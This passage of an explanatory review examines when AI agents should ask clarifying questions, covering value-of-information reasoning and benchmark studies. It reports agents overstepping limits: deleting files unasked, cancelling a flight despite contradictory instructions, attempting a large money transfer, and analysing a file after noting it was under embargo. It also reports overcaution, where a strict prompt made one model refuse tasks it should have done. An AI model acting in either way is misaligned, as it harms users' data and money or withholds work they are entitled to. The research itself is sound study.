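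Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, although testers who got through that many requests may also have been people who click quickly. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

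Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and would cause a loss of 1,000. A request for permission is then worth 0.17 early in the session, if the user catches 17% of dangerous commands, and 0.05 later, if they catch 5%. If reading a request costs 0.1, asking is worthwhile early but not later. Now suppose a filter sends the user only one command in twenty, including all the dangerous ones. Each request is then worth 1 even if the user catches only 5%, and with fewer requests they would probably catch more.

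Other studies also find that people approve actions they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed actions one at a time approved 40% of those that went beyond the task. Among the first 94 participants, those who instead wrote rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed individual actions.

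*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions had been approved automatically, often because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't tell the user enough. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

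An agent that learns from approvals can draw the wrong conclusion from them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving rather than growing trust. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a command is dangerous, and the user always approves safe commands. If the user catches only 5% of dangerous ones, an approval should lower the agent's estimate from 10% to about 9.5%. If the agent wrongly assumed that the user caught 90%, it would lower its estimate to about 1.1% and proceed with far too much confidence.

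## How can a language-model agent work out whether a question is worth asking?

The folder example came with two states, two actions, four payoffs and a known error rate for the owner. A *language-model agent*, a program that reads and writes text, usually starts with only a sentence. If a user types "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th Street?", the states are the things the user might have meant, such as the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or one of the television versions. The actions are the replies the agent could write, and the answers to a question are whatever the user might type back. Nobody has listed any of these or scored the replies, so the agent has no b(s), P(o|s) or U(a, s) for the EVSI formula.

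In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out that the probabilities a language model gives to sentences often change with typos and the length of the text. This makes them unreliable inputs for working out whether a question is worth asking. Their method, REVOIR, has the model write down a few possibilities and then rate them.

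### Rehearsing the question

REVOIR treats the conversation as an assistance game in which only the user knows the intention behind the request. When the request is a factual question, the agent goes through these steps before each message:

1. The model lists up to five interpretations of the request, each of which must call for a different reply.
2. It rates from 0 to 10 how well each interpretation fits the conversation so far. The program rescales the ratings so that they sum to 1 and uses them as the belief.
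3. The model writes the reply it would send now and rates it from 0 to 10 against each interpretation. The weighted average, divided by 10, is the expected reward of replying now.
4. It writes five clarifying questions. For each question and each interpretation, it plays a user who meant that interpretation and writes that user's answer. It then updates the belief, writes a new reply and rates it.
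5. The program subtracts the costs and asks the best question if that beats replying now.

Suppose the ratings for the Santa question are 6 for the 1947 film, 3 for the 1994 remake and 1 for a 1973 television film. The reply "Edmund Gwenn" is right for the first and wrong for the others, so its expected reward is 0.6. If asking "Which version do you mean?" always leads to the right name, the expected reward is 1 once the user answers.

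The paper calls this figure of 1 the "value of information". The term usually means the difference between 1 and 0.6, which is 0.4. The decision is the same either way, because REVOIR then compares the 1 with the 0.6. The cost of a message depends on its word count. It is zero up to a budget, for example 100 words for the user to read or 50 to write, and then rises to 1 at twice the budget.

A question is worth less if the agent can cover several interpretations in one reply. If a reply that names the actors in both the 1947 and the 1994 films scores 8 for each, its expected reward is 0.72, and the question is worth only 0.28. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of the models tested, often replied like this. With reasoning set above the minimal level, its direct replies scored higher than every method that asked questions. The scoring did not penalise long replies, so it may have overstated how much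 users would like them.

Good's theorem applies here only if the agent chooses from the same replies before and after the user's answer. REVOIR writes new replies each time, and a new one may be bad. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each new reply has an 80% chance of being within 0.05 of the best possible one. An agent that writes one reply then falls short of the best by at most 0.24 on average (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2). If it writes three and can pick the best of them, the average shortfall is at most 0.058. In the test with factual questions, REVOIR wrote only one.

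### Ambiguous questions and particular breakfasts

That test used CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions with a reference answer for each interpretation. A second language model played the user, and a judge model scored the final reply from 0 to 1. In one version the agent's first reply was final, while in the other the user could correct a reply that missed the point and the agent could try again. The table shows the results for the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B. REVOIR and the information-gain method had word budgets of 200 to read and 100 to write.

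| Method | Questions (reply final) | Score (reply final) | Questions (corrections allowed) | Corrections | Score (corrections allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Reason in text, then ask or reply (ReAct) | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.568 |
| Ask until entropy is low | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.541 |
| Information gain minus cost | 5.3 | 0.540 | 5.7 | 1.3 | 0.577 |
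| REVOIR | 4.0 | 0.544 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.562 |

A model that had seen the reference answer and put it in its own words scored 0.619, so there was little room for the methods' scores to differ. When the reply was final, REVOIR scored about the same as the information-gain method with a quarter fewer questions. With the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, the methods based on information gain and entropy also scored close to REVOIR, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. They kept asking while the belief was uncertain, even when more certainty would not have improved the reply.

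REVOIR's advantage over ReAct is less clear for the small model. ReAct scored almost the same with slightly fewer questions, and it processed about 2,600 tokens (pieces of words) per conversation, compared with REVOIR's 16,800. REVOIR had a clearer lead in score with Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, because ReAct agents built on those models asked hardly any questions.

The second test, ADAPT, involves cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects. The user has preferences that the agent can't see, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The score is the share of these preferences that the finished meal satisfies. REVOIR asked all its questions before it started cooking, whereas its rivals could also ask along the way. These are the results with Llama-3.1-70B for users whose preferences the agent had never seen:

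| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask useful questions | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| REVOIR | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR with other users' preferences as examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences when the examples included the user's own profile, while the fine-tuned model satisfied 44.1% for users it had trained on. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model, and it needed no training.

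The decision rule explains only part of these results, and how an agent represents its beliefs can evidently matter as much as how it values a question. The figures above come from a version that keeps a separate probability for each preference. A version that compared complete sets of preferences satisfied only 33–36% without examples, no better than ReAct.

Each question in this test had a cost of 0.0005, so a question was worth asking if it raised the share of satisfied preferences by 0.05 percentage points. REVOIR still stopped after about two questions, although an agent that knew the preferences did 9.5 points better. Either no single further question would have helped, or REVOIR underestimated the benefit of asking one.

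### When a correction can replace a question

Most earlier work on clarifying questions assumed that the conversation ends when the agent acts. If the user can object afterwards, the agent can also find out what they meant by acting. In the Santa example, replying "Edmund Gwenn" succeeds at once 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, the user says which version they meant and the agent gives the right name. Replying is therefore worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 1 before subtracting the user's effort, the same as asking first. But a question takes effort from the user every time, while a correction takes effort only when the guess was wrong. If a question and a correction take the same effort, the agent should reply without asking first.

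REVOIR reproduces this reasoning. With the budgets in the table, it went from 4.0 questions to 1.7 questions and 1.3 corrections, so the user had to answer or correct it 3.0 times in total instead of 4.0. This total rose for every other method that asked questions. With the smallest budget, REVOIR's total also rose, from 1.9 to 2.2, perhaps because it had few questions left to cut.

A simple formula shows when this works. Let p be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, d the chance that the user notices in time to put it right, k the cost of a correction, and L the loss if the mistake stands. If a question would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

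c < p × [d × k + (1 − d) × L]

Suppose the assistant moves deleted folders to a recycle bin, and there is a 5% chance that somebody wants the folder. Having to restore it is a loss of 1 to the owner, and losing it for good is a loss of 100. If the owner always notices a missing folder in time, a question is worth only 0.05, so the assistant should nearly always delete without asking. If the owner notices in time in 90% of cases, a question is worth about 0.55. If deletion is permanent, it is worth 5.

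Corrections therefore can't replace questions before an irreversible act, or when people discover the mistake too late. A traveller may not notice that an agent has booked the wrong airport until the day of the flight. REVOIR's tests did not cover such cases. A rejected reply earned nothing but did no damage, and the only penalty was for words. REVOIR also estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight of the most likely interpretation, which in effect assumes that users catch every mistake. A designer who used REVOIR for an agent that can delete files would have to treat permanent deletions as impossible to correct and give them a large penalty.

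### Raising the stakes

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) describes a simpler method than REVOIR, which appeared eight months later. The agent chooses from a fixed list of actions and asks only questions with a few possible answers, such as yes or no. The model outputs a probability for each possibility, predicts how the user would answer in each case, and outputs new probabilities as if it had received each answer. The program then calculates the VoI as a difference and applies the usual rule with a fixed cost per question.

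One of their tests mixes two guessing games. Identifying one of 100 animals is worth 1, and diagnosing one of 15 medical conditions is worth 10. In one pair of games, each question cost 0.05, and the researchers compared their method with a rule that has the model ask questions until it is 90% confident. Under the confidence rule, the model took 17 questions to identify an alpaca. With the VoI method, it took eight and answered at 55% confidence. In the medical game, the model following the confidence rule stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome, at 90% confidence. The VoI method estimated that another question was still worth 0.70, so the model continued to the thirteenth and correctly diagnosed constipation. This is a single pair of games, but it illustrates why one confidence threshold can't suit both high and low stakes.

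The researchers also tested the method on flight recommendations and online shopping, and compared it with fixed numbers of questions, confidence thresholds and a prompt telling the model to ask when necessary. They report that it matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, and that both exceptions occurred when the query cost was high. The next table shows the average score in the guessing games with Gemini-2.5-Flash.

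| Cost per question | Best-tuned rival | VoI method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

At a cost of 0.20 per question, the agent did worse than its best rival, which never asked. An agent that estimated the value of its questions correctly could not expect to do worse than one that never asked, so this agent must have overestimated that value. One likely cause is picking the highest of several noisy estimates. If five questions are all worthless, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will be about 0.12 on average. With GPT-4.1, the agent also asked almost as many questions when the cost rose from 0.01 to 0.05. The average fell only from 11.8 to 11.5 for animals and from 8.1 to 8.0 for diagnoses.

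### Giving the model the odds

Both of these methods do the arithmetic outside the model. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) instead puts the relevant probabilities in the model's instructions and lets it decide. Its agents consult a search engine or run a test rather than ask a person, but the choice has the same form. Each search or test multiplies the final reward by a discount, so it lowers the expected reward more when the agent is likely to succeed.

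The first experiment used a puzzle in which one of three boxes holds a prize of 1, and each look inside a box multiplies the prize by γ. The best policy is to open boxes in order from most to least likely, and to commit to one as soon as its probability exceeds γ. Qwen3-8B followed this policy in 23% of 100 puzzles without the probabilities and in 94% with them. The 23% is a weak baseline, since an agent without the probabilities can't know which box to open first. The 20% that the same model scored when it had the probabilities but could not reason before answering is a more informative comparison.

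In a more realistic test, the model answered 1,000 questions about obscure facts and could search for a document first. Searching gave it a 58% chance of being right. If searching halved the reward, the model should search only when its chance of being right without searching was below 29%. The model's stated confidence in its unaided answers had an average error of 62 percentage points. Ding and colleagues used questions with known answers to correct these confidence figures, which cut the error to 3 points. With the corrected figure in its instructions, the model's average reward was 0.293 per question, compared with 0.283 without it, 0.226 for never searching and 0.213 for always searching.

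The third test required the model to read a data file without knowing its format. It could test one feature of the format at a time or try some code. A small separate model guessed the format from the file's name and was right about 67% of the time. These guesses raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.240. The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning, with and without the guesses. The model trained with the guesses continued to adapt to the costs and earned a reward of 0.268. The model trained without them learned to run a test first every time, even when trying the code cost less, and earned 0.259.

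These gains are small except on the puzzle. Correcting the stated confidence may matter more for agents that question people, because REVOIR and the method of Dong and colleagues both take their probabilities straight from the model. A badly overconfident agent will calculate that it has little to gain by asking.

### A price list for a robot

A robot that receives an instruction may need to refuse it as well as carry it out or ask about it. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, published in November 2026, starts from a table of losses that the robot's operator can set:

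| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot estimates the probability that the instruction is of each kind and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. With this table, it should execute the instruction only if

P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(infeasible) + 18 × P(unsafe)

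If the only doubt is whether the instruction is ambiguous, the robot needs to be 83% sure that it is clear before it acts. If the only doubt is whether the instruction is unsafe, the robot needs to be almost 95% sure that it is safe. When the operator changes a loss, these thresholds change too, and nobody has to refit the probabilities.

A statistical model fitted to 432 labelled household instructions calculates the probabilities from eleven outputs of a language model. In ten of these outputs, the language model names the kind of instruction, and in the last it rates how ambiguous, infeasible and risky the instruction is.

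The ten votes alone can be misleading because they are often unanimous. The program must still leave some probability for the kinds that received no votes, and the calibration data determine how much. With one model, a unanimous "clear" left about 3.8% for each of the other three kinds. This made the right side of the inequality 25 × 0.038 = 0.95, more than the 0.89 on the left, so the robot asked about every clear instruction. A robot using only votes did this in two of the six set-ups (three small models, each with and without a short reasoning step). Adding the ratings fixed the problem.

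On 441 new household instructions, CATWAY's average loss was 0.28. The same models averaged 0.83 when Derner simply told them to execute, ask or refuse, and 0.57 when the prompt also included the table of losses. CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests, and with the simple prompt the models executed only one across all six set-ups, so most of the reduction in loss came from other decisions. CATWAY also made the robot more hesitant, executing 72% of the clear household instructions at once, compared with 92% with the simple prompt.

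The table uses a fixed cost for asking, but the cost also depends on what the robot does after the reply. If the person insists on an unsafe instruction, the robot may still carry it out. The 2 in the table equals 1 for the question plus 1 for a one-in-twenty chance of a loss of 20. Derner also tried a *sequential* cost, which is the cost of the question plus the average loss from the decision after the reply. The averages came from 141 instructions with scripted replies.

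| Average loss per instruction | Fixed price | Sequential price |
|---|---|---|
| First decision, household | 0.277 | 0.352 |
| Whole exchange, household | 0.615 | 0.637 |
| Whole exchange, two other kinds of robot | 0.352 | 0.348 |

The first row favours the fixed price because it scores decisions with the same table that the fixed rule minimises. The other rows add 1 for every question and include mistakes made after the reply. The sequential price is meant to reduce this total, but it did no better than the fixed price. It uses one average for all instructions of the same kind, which may be too crude to show which replies would help.

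### Imagined users and real ones

In REVOIR, one model supplies the interpretations, the imagined answers, the replies and the ratings, so a blind spot can affect all of them. If the user meant a stage version of the film and the model does not generate that interpretation, the agent will not rate any question about it as worth asking. The agent may also rate its own reply too highly and conclude that the user's answer would not improve it.

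REVOIR and the method of Dong and colleagues also look only one question ahead, so an agent using either method would not ask Ana or Ben about the swapped names.

The users in these experiments were simulated or scripted. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked theirs against nine people, who read old conversations and judged whether the last reply would have satisfied them. They agreed with the program in 72 of 89 cases, but accepted 10 of the 18 replies it had rejected, which suggests that real users would send fewer corrections. The automatic scores matched people's preferences in 41 of the 57 comparisons where people had a preference. In another check, the simulated user dismissed one question in five with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR does not account for such replies, but it still had the highest score when the reply was final. None of these studies measured how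 much a question annoyed a real person.

None of the four papers tested the strongest public models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash from 2025, and Ding and colleagues used only the small Qwen3-8B. REVOIR's tests used two Llama-3.1 models, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. CATWAY's tests used Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, which are recent but small and inexpensive.

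Stronger models may have less need for CATWAY. Outside the household test, CATWAY was not significantly better than the prompt with the table of losses in four of the six set-ups, including all three in which the model reasoned first. That prompt requires one output per decision instead of CATWAY's eleven.

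## Do language-model agents ask at the right moments?

Most language-model agents ask or act depending on their training and instructions, without calculating what a question is worth. They can therefore err by acting when an answer would have been worth more than the cost of the query, or by asking when no answer would change what they do.

Failing to ask a useful question can lose more than asking a needless one. Suppose a query costs 1 and the folder's owner has a perfect memory. An assistant that deletes the folder without asking gives up 5 − 1 = 4 on average, while one that needlessly asks which colleague made the folder loses 1. A needless question never loses more than its cost, but an agent may ask many of them.

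*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks with details missing, running 100 sessions for each model. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Gemini 3 Flash probably asked too little. An agent that always asks would get a perfect score on a test made up entirely of vague requests, so GPT-5.2's 52% could reflect either good judgment or a habit of asking. The questions also came late, on average 43% of the way through GPT-5.2's actions and 50% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5's for the first question, when a wrong guess could already have wasted a lot of work.

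Those tasks came from *LHAW* (2026), whose grading scheme also flags questions that repeat earlier ones or ask for something the task already states. It doesn't flag questions about missing details that wouldn't affect the result.

### Facts that matter and their twins

To catch those questions, a tester has to know what each answer would change. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called Ask2Decide, with 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. In each task, the *agent* receives a short request and some incomplete or outdated records. The *operator*, a real or simulated person, knows facts that the records lack, such as that one vehicle must return by 10:00. The *judge* knows everything and scores the agent's plans.

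The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing. The operator can send at most 15 messages. The agent knows that its first plan counts. If the operator rejects that plan, the agent may revise it twice, and the judge scores the final version separately.

A plan's loss, ℓ, is 1 if nobody could carry it out under the true conditions. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. To value a hidden fact h, a solver compares the problem without the fact, θ, with the problem that includes it, θₕ. It looks for the plan x whose worse result across the two is best:

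Δ = minₓ max{ ℓ(x; θ), ℓ(x; θₕ) }

This is the minimax regret of not knowing the fact. Suppose the best routes total 100 km if a vehicle may stay out until 11:40, and 110 km if it must be back by 10:00. The 100 km plan fails if the vehicle has to be back early. The 110 km plan works in both cases and is at most 10% longer than necessary, so the regret is 0.10.

A fact can lower the best possible profit and still have zero regret. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers that profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the same blend remains best, so the agent had no reason to ask. Regret also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task about shared rides, a 25-minute limit on each ride has a regret of 0 for an agent that knows only the records and 0.141 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. Tang and colleagues count a fact as relevant if either figure is above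 zero.

They also add *twins*, facts that resemble relevant ones but concern a different object and have no regret. In the ride task, the first vehicle's early return changes the best plan, while a similar rule for the second vehicle does not. An agent that asks about everything should learn relevant facts and twins equally often.

| Model | Questions per task | Loss when told everything | Loss of first plan | Loss of final plan | Relevant facts learned before first plan | Twins learned before first plan |
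|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 3% | 0% |

When the models had to ask for the facts, their first plans were impossible to carry out on between 58% (GPT-6.1 Sol) and 98% (GLM-5.3 Flash) of tasks. This fell to 5–28% when they received all the facts at the start, so most of the failures came from missing information. Asking more questions didn't solve this. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions on average and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. The other three models belong to lighter "Flash" lines, so the table does not describe the strongest models of late 2026.

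GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, but its loss still fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after its plans were rejected. A rejection, like a user's correction, can replace a question, but only if somebody checks the plan before it is carried out.

The comparison with twins is probably too harsh. The solver works from the actual rule for the second vehicle, which changes nothing, but the agent doesn't know the rule until it asks. If an earlier deadline was possible and would have changed the plan, the question may have had a positive expected value. Regret also doesn't account for how likely a fact is or the cost of a question. This objection doesn't explain why the models missed so many relevant facts.

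The main results use a simulated operator, which Tang and colleagues adjusted to match 79 sessions with 19 people. After a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, while an ordinary simulated operator did so in 7%. Tests with such cooperative simulated users may therefore overstate how easily agents recover from a bad guess. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also planned worse when it had to ask real people for missing facts. On 22 tasks, 33% of its first plans were infeasible, compared with 6% when people gave it all the facts at the start.

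### Knowing when to stop

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a broader skill, recognising when not to go ahead. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. Each pair has a task the agent should carry out and a version with a single change that means it should stop, where either asking a question or refusing counts as correct.

The main score is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both versions right. An agent that always acts or always stops scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%. If the task involves changing something, a program checks whether the agent made the change. GPT-5.4 judges whether the agent's reply tells the user about the problem. The next table gives the eight kinds of situation and the scores of the two best models.

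| Reason to stop | Example | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | Send "the patient's record", with no patient named | 69% | 55% |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up" a mailbox | 33% | 50% |
| Conflicting demands | Book the same cabin class and a different one | 64% | 69% |
| High stakes | Post the user's salary to a company channel | 53% | 48% |
| Inadequate tools | Convert a file without a tool that can write the new format | 97% | 80% |
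| Failed tool | A necessary step always returns an error | 49% | 66% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says 2 pm, the calendar says 3 pm | 37% | 40% |
| Risk discovered on the way | Temporary files turn out to carry a "do not delete" label | 74% | 67% |

Both models did best when they lacked a tool, which is easy to see from the list of tools. Conflicting evidence was the hardest situation on average across all 17 models tested. Here are the overall results for the newer and larger ones:

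| Model | Acts when it should | Stops when it should | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 65% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 79% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 66% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 61% | 53% |
| GLM-5 | 82% | 62% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 78% | 60% | 46% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 84% | 50% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87% | 43% | 37% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 52% | 34% |

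The other eight scored between 33% (GPT-4o) and 50% (GPT-5). Each model did each task once, so differences of a few points mean little. Only Claude Opus 4.7 was better at stopping than at acting. Newer models have since replaced most of the 17.

An agent that weighed the value of a question would be more careful when its action could do lasting damage. The models showed no clear sign of this. GPT-5.4 classed 63% of their replies as refusals when the task involved changing something, and 62% when it only required a report. In one task, the user asked Gemini 3 Flash to archive a file and then permanently delete everything in the documents folder. It did so without asking, deleting the archive it had just made.

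Some agents stopped too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In another case, GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro tried to transfer $5 million from a personal account and failed only because the account held less than $5,000.

AgentAbstain assigns no query cost or payoffs. The test's designers decide when stopping is right, and a real user might find some of the questions unnecessary. However, three annotators checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94–98% of them well designed.

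### Forcing an agent to ask

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 tasks in a web browser. A simulated user rewrote each task in the words of a particular kind of person, such as a retired traveller or a busy manager, and often left something out. The agent could ask up to five questions. The models asked 609, or about one question for every five runs, and only 24% of these concerned something the user had left out.

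Li and colleagues then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. The share of requirements it met fell slightly, from 43.4% to 42.1%. When it had the original, complete instructions for tasks that involved an action, the share fell from 58.3% to 47.2% because the simulated user replied with new constraints. The scoring still used the original instructions, so some of this drop may come from the agent following the new constraints.

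Better questions could have recovered only part of the lost score. In 60% of the cases where a rewritten request lowered the score, the agent worked on what the user asked for but got it wrong. Requirements the user never mentioned were the main cause in only 17%.

### What records of real use can show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users auto-approved its actions more often.

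Claude sorted the reasons for these stops and interruptions into groups. The table shows the most common ones.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
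| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Asking for a password is worthwhile if the agent can't continue without it. Offering a choice is worthwhile only if users sometimes pick an option the agent wouldn't have. In some of the cases where users interrupted to supply context, the agent probably should have asked for it. In others, the user may not have noticed that anything was missing until they saw the agent's work.

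Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which it presents a plan for approval, may affect how often it stops. The records also don't show what would have happened without an answer. If the agent guesses wrong and nobody notices, the records contain no interruption. An approval doesn't prove that the guess was right either, because people who get many requests tend to stop reading them.

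A developer could learn more by having the agent record, before each question, what it would do without an answer. If the answer changes the agent's plan one time in ten, and each change saves 20 minutes of work, a question is worth two minutes of the user's time on average. For decisions that are easy to reverse, the developer could also withhold a random sample of questions and see how much worse the results are.

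*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examines one long programming project in which a person and Claude Code tried to make code run faster. Claude Code asked the person 35 structured questions, and 24 of them included an option to stop or accept the current result. The large improvements came after the person's own questions, which challenged a supposed limit or directed the agent to another part of the system. None came after a message that gave the agent information it lacked. This is only one project, but it suggests that an agent can appear cautious by asking a question when it is proposing to give up too early.

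Users also differ in how much they want to be asked. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study of 11,579 programming sessions in which developers rarely specified a task at the start and refined their requests as they went. *SWE-chat* (2026) identifies a group of "vague requesters", who leave details out and let the agent decide. Asking these users a question returns a decision they wanted the agent to make. The largest group in that study had a stable goal and corrected the agent's work in detail. For them, correcting the agent may often work as well as answering its questions.

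### Why agents ask badly

One reason language-model agents may ask too rarely is that training rewards finished answers. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else, and the exercise ends if it asks a question. A guess with a 10% chance of success then has an expected reward of 0.1, while asking gets 0, so the model learns never to ask. If a simulated user answers and the exercise continues, asking can raise its expected reward.

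Liu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for this. They separate a model's ability to tell the two versions of a task apart from its general readiness to stop. Let H be the share of tasks on which the model stops when it should, and F the share on which it stops when it should act. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a positive c means a bias towards acting. Between DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, d′ barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76. The newer model was about as good at recognising problems but more inclined to carry on regardless, which is what one would expect if its training rewarded action. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher d′ than Gemini 3 Flash (2.06 against 1.49) and a weaker bias towards acting, so more capable models don't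 always have this problem.

Another explanation is poor calibration, such as the overconfidence that Ding and colleagues found in the small model Qwen3-8B. But better confidence estimates would not help an agent that ignores a warning it has noticed. In AgentAbstain, when the reason to stop appeared only during the task, 74% of failures came after the agent had received that reason in a tool's output. In one case, GPT-5.4 noted that a file was confidential and under embargo, then analysed it anyway.

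Finally, these agents are given no query cost. An agent can't know whether a user would rather answer ten questions or put up with one mistake, and users differ on this. This could explain why a model asks too much or too little overall, but not why GPT-6.1 Sol learned as many twins as relevant facts on the larger tasks, since it was already asking plenty of questions there.

### What prompting and training change

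Liu and colleagues tried adding a mild or a strict instruction to the prompt. The mild one was a single sentence that allowed the agent to ask or decline if something was unclear. The strict one told it to check for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and not to proceed if it found any. The table shows the share of pairs in which the agent got both versions right.

| Model | No added instruction | Mild | Strict |
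|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 56% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37% | 48% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% | 56% | 51% |

The strict instruction greatly improved the two models that had stopped too rarely, but it made Claude Opus 4.7 worse. That model began stopping on tasks where it should have acted, and the share of those tasks on which it acted correctly fell from 76% to 56%. The researchers wrote the strict version with the benchmark's eight situations in mind, so it may help less elsewhere.

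Developers can also train a model to ask. Anthropic says it puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing instead of making assumptions. The company cites Claude Code's higher rate of questions on complex tasks as a sign that this works. But this isn't a comparison with a version of Claude that lacked the training, and any agent has more to ask about on complex tasks.

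*CLEAT* (2026) describes a method that trains agents to ask according to the value of a question. On a mix of vague instructions and complete ones, an agent trained this way asked a question for 85.6% of the vague ones and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases. Both figures were higher than those of the other methods tested, some of which asked at similar rates but differed widely in accuracy. The test compares training methods, so it doesn't show how the strongest public models behave. It also counts a question as correct whenever the instruction is vague, whether or not the answer would be worth the user's time.
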